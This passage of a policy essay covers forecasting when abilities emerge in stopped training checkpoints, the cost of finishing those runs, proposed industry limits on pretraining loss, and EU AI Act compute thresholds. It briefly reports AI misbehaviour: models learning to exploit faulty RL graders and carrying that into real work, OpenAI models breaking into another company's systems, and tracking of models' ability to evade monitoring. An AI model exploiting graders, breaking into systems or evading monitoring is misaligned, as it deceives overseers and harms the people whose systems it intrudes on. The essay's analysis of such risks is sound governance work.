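A forecast counted as successful if its error was at most 0.1 in loss. That is generous, judging by the researchers' own forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems, because an error of that size can mean a large difference in model size. Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all scored below 0.2% on APPS. After fine-tuning them, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast, since it concerned a larger Llama 2 model that did not exist.

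The forecasts were also sensitive to the choice of data and checkpoints. For CommonsenseQA, one random sample of the fine-tuning data gave an error of 0.035 and another gave 1.557. The MMLU forecast made without the last four checkpoints was off by 2.3, when the true value was only 1.8. A developer would notice an error that large, because the forecast would imply either an impossible negative loss or an ability that the tested checkpoints should already have shown. Smaller errors would be harder to spot. On GSM8K, a forecast failed even though one made from fewer checkpoints had succeeded.

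In a side experiment on MMLU, Snell and colleagues tried putting five examples in the prompt instead of none, and then tried a learned prefix that steers the model without changing its weights. Neither noticeably changed the loss at which improvement began. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, shifted that point about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at the smallest setting. An evaluator who only improves the prompts could therefore miss an ability that low-rank fine-tuning would bring out.

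The developer of a stopped model already knows L and wants to know D. Solving the two equations for a threshold score s gives

log D = ((L + (s − B)/A − C) / k)^(1/α)

This estimates how many fine-tuning examples the checkpoint needs to reach s. Snell and colleagues did not test the law in this direction, and they chose the straight line to locate where improvement starts, not to predict scores far above that point. The formula is safest for predicting when a stand-in score will first rise above chance.

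Like Sun and Dredze, they can't say whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms the model already has, but describes predicting which abilities fine-tuning can bring out as an unsolved problem.

### Later forecasts

Nobody appears to have tested the law again on larger or newer models, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still includes it among ways to forecast behavior that matters for safety. In the closest later work, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models hints instead of fine-tuning them. A hint could be part of a worked solution, or a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each word. Even small models scored above zero with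 enough help, and their accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew. The researchers fitted a single S-shaped curve:

accuracy = max(F, M + (A − M) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the size of the hint, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. F, M and A set the floor and ceiling, and the β's are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model without a hint.

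One forecast, based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of its true 25.9%. An ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low. The forecast used the stronger model as the hint and needed several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, the average error across forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives a likely reason. In ten runs at each size of Pythia, an open series of models, the same ability could appear at very different points in training, and the developer of a frontier model usually has only one run.

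Researchers can use hints to forecast what more pretraining would do, but not to estimate how much fine-tuning a checkpoint needs. Hints also require problems with verified solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try them on safety tests, but suggest that for an agent's task, a hint could replay the first part of a successful attempt, much as Yu and colleagues do.

METR's template calls for a full round of testing whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Snell and colleagues could forecast across about a fourfold gap in compute on their two best tasks, and about a twofold gap on the other two. Finishing the pretraining of the 500-billion-parameter model would add only 22% to its compute, so under METR's rule, a developer who had tested the stopped checkpoint could finish the run without testing again, unless six months had passed.

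### Precursor abilities as warning signs

Some skills may show that a dangerous ability is close before scores on any test of that ability change. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from a group that studies deception by AI models, defines a precursor as a smaller skill that the dangerous capability requires. Apollo proposes ranking precursors by how close they are to catastrophic risk and having developers tell government AI safety institutes when a model first shows one.

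If a dangerous ability requires a certain skill, a model that robustly lacks the skill can't have the ability. Having the skill proves much less, because the model may lack something else the ability requires. METR's template uses such precursor skills as a first screen. Its "pre-hazard" thresholds are scores on inexpensive tests, set well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of early 2024. A developer whose model reaches a threshold has to start fuller testing. Current frontier models would almost certainly exceed such thresholds, so the screen is useful mainly to smaller developers.

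A near-threshold checkpoint may stop before the warning sign appears. In the training runs analyzed in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), the sign appeared about 84% of the way through the training needed to gain the ability. If the same fraction held for an ability that the 500-billion-parameter model would have gained at the end of its planned run, at 36.7 trillion tokens, the sign would have appeared at about 31 trillion, after the developer had stopped training. The fraction may well differ for other abilities, and most of the abilities that worry developers have no known warning sign.

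Measuring how often a warning is false also requires training runs in which the ability never appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* proposes creating them deliberately, for instance by removing the training data that the ability depends on. Models trained on filtered data, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*, could serve as examples for factual knowledge.

Early evidence from an unfinished model can correctly signal danger, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. In the finished model's system card, OpenAI (2026) classes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

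### What developers report about fine-tuning

Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For chemical and biological risk, the Mythos 5.1 card lists expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to obtain dangerous help), trials measuring how much the model helps people, and automated tests. The list does not include fine-tuning the model on the tasks to see how far its scores would rise. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst case before publishing the model's weights.

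Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise describes using a helpful-only variant, with reduced safety training, for the influence-campaign test. Testing such variants uncovers abilities that safety training suppresses, but it can miss latent ones that need further training. That gap matters much more if somebody steals the weights than if people reach the model only through its developer's service, where they usually can't train it as they like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related possibility, that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale, among the limits of its analysis of misaligned models.

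### What finishing the example model would cost

Once a developer has an estimate of the training that remains, the computing bill is simple to work out:

cost = FLOP / (useful FLOP per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimates assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak for 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 runs in *Deep Ignorance* and *ZGCM-1* work out to roughly 3.8 × 10¹⁴ and 5.8 × 10¹⁴, though they trained much smaller models. The table gives the cost at $2 and $3 per chip-hour. The $2 price is on the low side, since the *PostTrainBench* budget implies up to $3 for an H100.

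| Further training of the 500-billion-parameter model | FLOP | Chip-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 9 × 10²⁰ | 625 | $1,250 | $1,900 |
| Fine-tuning on 63 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 131,000 | $260,000 | $390,000 |
| A large post-training run | 10²⁴ | 694,000 | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |
| Learning-rate decay over 1.2 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
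| The remaining 6.7 trillion tokens of pretraining | 2 × 10²⁵ | 13.9 million | $28 million | $42 million |

At $2 an hour, the pretraining up to the stop cost about $125 million. The smallest fine-tuning run costs a hundred-thousandth of that, and finishing the pretraining costs a little over a fifth. Which row applies depends on what the checkpoint lacks, so it has to be tested before the remaining training can be priced.

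The number of chips matters as well as the cost. The weights alone take 1,000 gigabytes, and full training with the optimizer state needs about seven times as much. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so full fine-tuning needs about 90 chips before allowing for working space. On 128 chips, the 300-million-token run would take about five hours. Low-rank fine-tuning could use far fewer chips, since 13 can hold the weights. Few organizations could arrange to use 10,000 chips for the 58 days needed to finish the pretraining, and even fewer could hide it.

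For the cheap runs, computing is the smallest part of the cost. A fuller estimate is

total = data + labor + (cost of one run) / q

where q is the chance that a run succeeds. If only one fine-tuning run in 20 works, the computing still comes to just $25,000. Making data on the scale of WMDP, by contrast, would cost at least $200,000. Three months of work by one engineer paid, say, $400,000 a year would add $100,000. On these assumptions the $1,250 run becomes a project of about $325,000, and someone who already had the data and the skill would pay less than a tenth of that.

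Checking whether a training run worked also costs money. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs about $3,000 to $5,000 at list prices. That is more than the smallest fine-tuning run costs, though someone who runs a model on their own chips would avoid the provider's markup.

Failures are much more expensive in a large run. If each post-training attempt costs $1.4 million and one in four succeeds, a success would cost $5.6 million on average. The $1.4 million may be too low, because RL uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. The project would also need thousands of tasks with reliable graders, and people who can keep a large cluster running.

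### How better methods lower the bill

The resources needed to finish training a checkpoint fall over time even if the checkpoint never changes. On *PostTrainBench*, the best agent's score nearly doubled between March and August 2026 with the same models and computing time. Better data can also reduce the training needed. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their pretraining text. The newer version began to improve on MMLU at a loss of 2.32 and the older at 2.23, measured on the same test text, so the newer one didn't have to predict text as well before the ability appeared.

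Neither result gives a yearly rate for frontier training. Falling prices for using AI models don't give one either, because they also reflect smaller models and more efficient ways of running them. But the arithmetic is simple for any assumed rate. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor r each year, then after t years

cost = initial cost / rᵗ

The table takes r = 2 and keeps the price of a chip-hour at $2.

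| Years after stopping | Large post-training run | Remaining pretraining | Whole pretraining run from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.4 million | $28 million | $153 million |
| 1 | $690,000 | $14 million | $76 million |
| 2 | $350,000 | $7 million | $38 million |
| 3 | $170,000 | $3.5 million | $19 million |

With r = 3, the remaining pretraining would cost only about $1 million after three years. Cheaper chips would lower every figure further.

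The stolen file also becomes less valuable as methods improve. At first it saves a thief $125 million compared with training the model from scratch, but after three years at r = 2 it saves about $16 million. By then, training an equivalent model from scratch would cost less than finishing the checkpoint would have cost on the day the run stopped.

Some improvements won't help an old checkpoint. A more efficient model design usually requires a new training run, and better pretraining text can't replace the text the model has already been trained on. Better fine-tuning examples, RL methods and software for training agents are easier to apply to existing weights, so the cost of post-training may fall faster than the cost of finishing pretraining. At r = 2, the fine-tuning run that cost $260,000 when the developer stopped would cost $65,000 two years later. For this reason, METR's template calls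 for full testing at least every six months, even if the developer has done no further training.

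## Choosing where to stop a training run

The cost of finishing a checkpoint depends partly on where its training stopped. A developer, or a group of developers with an agreement, can set the stopping point by training compute, pretraining loss, test scores after elicitation, or how fast AI is speeding up AI research. None of these metrics tracks danger directly, so it also needs a safety margin.

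### A margin measured in compute

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that it could easily train past a threshold by accident. Models come in a few fixed sizes, testing in the middle of a run takes effort, and a serious test is slow because it probably includes fine-tuning. To leave a margin, Anthropic set its tests to trigger slightly below the levels of ability it feared, and planned to repeat them at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts better training methods as additional compute, so a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with methods twice as efficient counts as 4 × 10²⁵.

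The company aimed for a sixfold buffer between the trigger and the level of concern. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁶, so the tests are set to trigger at 10²⁶. In the worst case, the company tests a model just below 10²⁶, finds nothing, and tests again at almost 4 × 10²⁶. The tests now trigger at two-thirds of the dangerous level, so effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 while the evaluators finish their work.

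That factor of 1.5 also has to cover anything that somebody could add to the checkpoint afterward. If later training is worth a factor g in effective compute, the checkpoint is sure to stay below the dangerous level only if

test interval × g < buffer

With Anthropic's figures, g has to be under 1.5. Fine-tuning the model during the tests helps keep g low, because g then covers only the training that the evaluators did not try. To allow for a g of 2.5, Anthropic would have to test at every doubling or widen the buffer to more than tenfold.

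As Anthropic described its policy, correct use would produce models that barely trigger the tests but remain slightly below the real threshold. The company would then pause unless its safeguards were ready. Following the policy well would therefore have left Anthropic storing checkpoints that were close to the threshold.

A limit on raw FLOP doesn't account for better methods. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan disclosed in his reply to Pachocki that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research.

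Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the total compute a company spends on making AI more capable. Their definition deliberately overcounts so that companies can't escape the limit by relabeling their work. It also treats activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for slowing a whole company. But the fine-tuning in s1 took about seven GPU hours, so a limit of this kind would not stop anyone from adding a dangerous capability to a checkpoint that was already close to having it.

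### What company policies promise

Anthropic loosened its commitment in February 2026, with version 3 of the policy. It no longer promised to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, and instead said it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no numerical margin. A test score above a preset level leads to a closer assessment. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. The company set out to rewrite its safety rules after its models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026.

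Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to Anthropic's original scheme. In the first version, from 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version dropped those figures but kept a buffer by using alert thresholds, which are meant to warn the company early enough that a model doesn't reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If a model reaches an alert threshold before adequate safeguards exist, the company may pause deployment or further development.

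These promises leave each company to decide when to stop, and a company that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company gives this as one of its arguments for shared limits.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

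On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on such limits, using pretraining loss as the shared measure alongside other measurements. He regards loss as the best guide to AI progress because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. He also published OpenAI's figures, although competitors can use them to see more clearly where the company stands.

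A small difference in loss can matter a great deal. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives losses for 13 models, which OpenAI scored on the same held-out sample of its own code. Loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, or from about 2.7 to 2.2 in perplexity. Over that range, OpenAI's models became fluent in conversation, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and most recently produced results on open mathematical problems.

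Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fixed margin in loss therefore lasts for much less time than it used to. A gap of 0.05 would have taken more than two years to close at the old rate, and would take about four months at the new one.

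Under Pachocki's proposal, a limit would stay in place until developers understood their models better and had better ways to monitor them, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. He did not say where to set the first limit or when it should take effect.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, added on November 30 that the limits should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In their view, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

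### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki names four problems with his own measure. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it has no fixed relation to tests that anyone can act on, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list and assess these problems for the AI Futures Project in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

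Much of the trouble with comparison comes from tokenizers. A tokenizer that puts more text into each token leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions, which raises the average loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text corrects for this:

loss per byte = L × T / B

T is the number of tokens in the test text and B is its size in bytes. Suppose a text of a million bytes is 250,000 tokens under an old tokenizer and 225,000 under a new one. A model with a loss of 0.90 per token under the old tokenizer and a model with a loss of 1.00 per token under the new one both have a loss of 0.225 per byte, so they predict the text equally well. The companies would also have to use the same text. Each now tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls at two companies but not the losses themselves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly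 easily build a shared test set.

The missing link to practical tests is harder to fix. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. Without such predictions, a developer can't know whether a limit of 0.75 leaves a wide margin below a dangerous ability or none.

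The lowest possible loss, or floor, is also unknown, which adds to this uncertainty. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of what people write is arbitrary. If the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.70, a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.75 removes half of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes only a tenth. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried by the unknown floor or the missing link between loss and tests, because these problems mostly affect when to slow down, and they think it is already time to do so.

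### Equal loss and unequal ability

For a stopped checkpoint, the most important weakness of a loss-based limit is that it doesn't account for progress after pretraining, and Kaplan made this central to his reply of December 4. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but he objects to basing a limit on it. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models.

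| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

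The index is Anthropic's version of one made by the research group Epoch AI. The web page *Epoch AI* describes it as drawing on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Its method, item response theory, gives every model an ability θ and every benchmark a difficulty b. In a standard form, it fits them so that

expected score = σ(a × (θ − b))

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For a sense of scale, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals nine months of progress.

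A developer who had stopped at GPT-4o's loss, and judged the checkpoint by it, would have missed how much more the model could learn. Adding o3's ability still took a large RL effort, however.

Loss and capability have not always improved together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was falling slowly in those years. When it began to fall seven times faster in 2026, two capability indexes showed no matching change. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which would affect test scores but not loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

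### Getting around a limit on loss

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a company training a model never to write the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. Loss is the average of −ln p over all tokens in the test text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token, so a single Z would make the loss infinite even though the model could still be extremely capable.

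In a subtler case, a model might give one token in a hundred a probability a million times too low. Each such token adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, to the total loss, so the average loss per token rises by 0.138. That would hide roughly 70% of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's newest models.

Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would catch the obvious tricks by reading the training code and examining the data. The auditors could also fine-tune the model briefly to bring out what the company had hidden. It is less clear how they should treat a company that changes its tokenizer or trains for something other than predicting the next token, because it might have good reasons for doing so.

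Skipping the learning-rate decay is another ambiguous case. Yano and colleagues found that a model trained without the decay can be a better starting point for fine-tuning despite its higher loss. A company could therefore stop at the limit while the learning rate is still high, report the loss honestly, and keep a checkpoint that is better than its loss suggests. An auditor would have to finish the decay on a copy before measuring the loss.

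Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practice on. According to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, though Kaplan calls it preliminary and circumstantial. A model can learn to exploit a faulty grader, for example, and carry that behavior into real work. Kaplan says that a reliable science of alignment does not yet exist.

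The dispute over what RL adds leaves unclear how much capability a company would gain by moving its effort to RL. Ord's argument, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, implies that the gains would soon become expensive, though less so for a checkpoint that has had little RL.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would track loss along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait for some time after finishing a model that could advance the frontier before using it internally to develop stronger AI. Kaplan has also offered to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers.

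A loss limit's largest gap is that it leaves out the effects of RL. A limit on overall capability, measured by test scores, includes them, but it is hard to keep tests up to date as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Setting a margin on a test score is also hard because scores don't rise evenly with ability. A developer who stopped at 4% success on the 30-step task might think it had plenty of room, but raising accuracy on each step by seven percentage points would raise success to 40%.

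Multiple-choice scores are also erratic because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. The model is right only when it gives the correct option the highest probability. If further training raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.35 and that of one wrong answer from 0.25 to 0.40, the model's loss on the correct answer falls, but it now gets the question wrong.

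Even a well-designed test covers only the prompts, tools and training that the evaluators tried. A stopping rule based on test scores should therefore specify how much fine-tuning the evaluators do before testing and how much reasoning the model may do before answering. Developers would also need to retest stored checkpoints as these methods improve.

### Stopping on the pace of research

If AI does enough of the work of building its successors, progress may become too fast for people to supervise. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes five elements that Amodei wants in any AI legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.

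Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders would struggle to check a limit based on such figures. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it.

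A rise in capability scores doesn't show what caused it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 resembles OpenAI's in 2024. Large-scale RL may explain both, with Anthropic reaching that stage later. If so, ordinary RL would sometimes trigger a rule that slowed a company whenever its scores rose quickly, though the models would be just as capable whatever the cause.

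The pace of a company's research can show how long the margin before a dangerous ability will last, but not how close a particular checkpoint is to that ability. METR's template calls for testing at least every six months, which assumes that six months of progress won't use up the margin. A company whose research has doubled in speed would have to test at least every three months to keep the same protection.

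### While a limit holds

If pretraining loss were limited, developers would keep improving models by other means. OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index in the 11 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), with almost no change in pretraining loss. That is about 24 points a year, not far below the recent trend of 29. A similar limit today might slow progress more, because developers have already used the easiest gains from RL.

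Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter AI despite the limit on loss. They therefore think a lasting slowdown would have to cover more than pretraining.

Companies would also keep finding better pretraining methods, even if they couldn't use them yet. Lorica (2026) describes this as one of Anthropic's concerns in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues call the stock of unused improvements an overhang. If someone leaked or stole the methods, developers outside the agreement could move faster. A company that broke the agreement, or waited for it to end, could apply them all at once.

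One proposed remedy is to limit research on better pretraining methods as well as training runs. That would be harder to police than a limit on runs alone, since a company can test many ideas on small models. Other ways of slowing down also create overhangs. If companies move compute away from improving capabilities, they can move it back later, and if they delay releases, stronger models accumulate internally.

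### When a limit lifts

OpenAI's recent history may show what happens when a limit on training ends. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, in similar terms, and loss began to fall quickly at about that time. gw treats this account as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, much of the sudden acceleration was catching up, and lifting a formal limit could have a similar effect.

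Stored checkpoints would make the catch-up even faster. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed another 13.9 million chip-hours to finish pretraining. With 100,000 chips, its developer could finish in about six days after a limit was lifted. While the limit was in force, it might also have applied RL to a copy of the checkpoint, which would have given it working graders and a tested method for post-training the finished model.

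Pausing a training run at a late checkpoint may hold back very little capability, because the checkpoint may be only slightly behind the finished model. In a graph from METR's assessment of Anthropic, dprkay identified two internal models that seem to be checkpoints of the same pretrained models as two public ones. Each pair differed by about 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The pairings are a guess based on matching dates.

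Loosening the limit in small steps would reduce the jump. At the 2026 rate, a step of 0.02 in loss corresponds to about seven weeks of progress. A developer with a large overhang could cross several steps in a single run, so the agreement would also need a minimum wait at each step, long enough for evaluators to test the new model by fine-tuning it.

### The time a partial limit buys

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss despite these problems, although they prefer other proposals. An overhang makes a limit harmful only if the damage from faster progress after the limit ends outweighs the benefit of the earlier delay. The limit may also stay in place, or developers may lift it gradually. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst attempts at gaming and amend the standard. The proposal is incomplete because it omits post-training, and this is a reason to add further limits.

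A simple model shows how much time a limit could buy. Suppose a limit stops all progress for T months, after which developers catch up at a steady rate and rejoin the original trend k months later. An ability that would have arrived x months after the limit began now arrives late by

delay = T × (1 − x / (T + k))

The table assumes a 12-month limit and a 4-month catch-up.

| Arrival without a limit | Arrival with the limit | Delay |
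|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 12.75 | 9.75 months |
| Month 6 | Month 13.5 | 7.5 months |
| Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Month 15 | Month 15.75 | 0.75 months |

A limit delays every ability on the list, and delays the closest ones most. This is a reason to use limits for near-threshold checkpoints, where the dangerous ability may be only months away. However, a limit also makes abilities arrive closer together. The first and third in the table are nine months apart without a limit but little more than two months apart with one, which leaves less time to learn from the first before the next appears.

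A limit that covers only pretraining would cause a shorter delay. If post-training kept progress going at half the usual rate, the ability due in month 3 would arrive in month 6, a delay of three months instead of almost ten. Three months could still be enough to improve monitoring or secure the stored weights, if the developer used the time for that.

Larsen and colleagues would therefore make loss one of several limits and have a reasonable third party judge compliance. Loss is useful because a developer can compute it continuously during pretraining, long before the model can use the tools that most dangerous-capability tests require. Tests after fine-tuning and RL would set a separate limit on what developers do with the pretrained model. Developers would have to stop further training if a model crossed either limit, so a model like o3 could not pass merely because its loss matched GPT-4o's.

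## Writing compute rules that count later training

Laws apply more widely than agreements among developers, which bind only those who join. The main laws on advanced AI cover a model once its training compute passes a fixed number of FLOP. But a developer can stop training below that number, and someone else can train the model past it later. A few phrases in each law then determine who has to test the model, report on it and guard it.

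The 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is a useful test of those phrases. Its developer planned 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and stopped at 9 × 10²⁵. Finishing the run takes another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $28 million of computing at $2 per chip-hour.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs to this class. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the July 2026 changes to the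 Act did not suspend or delay these duties.

The example model passed 10²⁵ FLOP after 3.3 trillion of its 30 trillion tokens, so stopping at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't take it out of the class. Its developer should also have notified the European Commission early. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates the total compute before pretraining starts and has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

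Everything the original developer does to the model after pretraining begins is part of a single "lifecycle". If the developer returns to the checkpoint a year later and finishes the run, or has a contractor finish it, it still has the same model and the same duties.

The law is less clear about a checkpoint that never leaves the company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. A developer that permanently shelved the run could argue that its duties never took effect. That argument would fail if the developer used the checkpoint internally for work essential to a product or service it sells in the EU.

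### A buyer who finishes the run in the EU

Different rules apply when someone other than the original developer continues the training. That person becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that this threshold applies only to downstream actors.

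The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A third of 9 × 10²⁵ is 3 × 10²⁵, and someone who buys the checkpoint and finishes the run uses 2 × 10²⁵. A buyer who relied on the FAQ would therefore expect to have no obligations as a model provider, even if the extra training took the model over a dangerous threshold. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant.

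The answer changes if the buyer doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. The threshold for a model with systemic risk then drops to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Finishing the example run takes six times that amount, so the buyer would have to notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties. The buyer can count the parameters from the weights but may not know how many tokens the developer used. The seller could therefore relieve the buyer of these duties by disclosing the token count.

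Estimates can also be wrong by enough to matter. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so the true original compute could be as low as 6.3 × 10²⁵, which would put the line at 2.1 × 10²⁵. The buyer's true compute could be as high as 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is above that line.

The original developer appears to keep much of the responsibility for modifications below the threshold. The Commission makes those who carry out large modifications responsible because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how these will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The developer in the example would then have to consider what the checkpoint could become with up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training, far more than any evaluator adds in a fine-tuning test.

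The rules leave a wider gap for a run that stops just short of 10²⁵. Suppose every figure in the example were a tenth as large, so the developer stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ and the buyer added 2 × 10²⁴. The compute used to train inherited weights counts toward a model's total, so the finished model is at 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the presumption threshold. But the buyer used less than a third of the original compute, and the developer never crossed the threshold and may not know that anyone has. The guidelines don't clearly require either of them to notify the Commission. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but only if someone brings the model to its attention.

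### California

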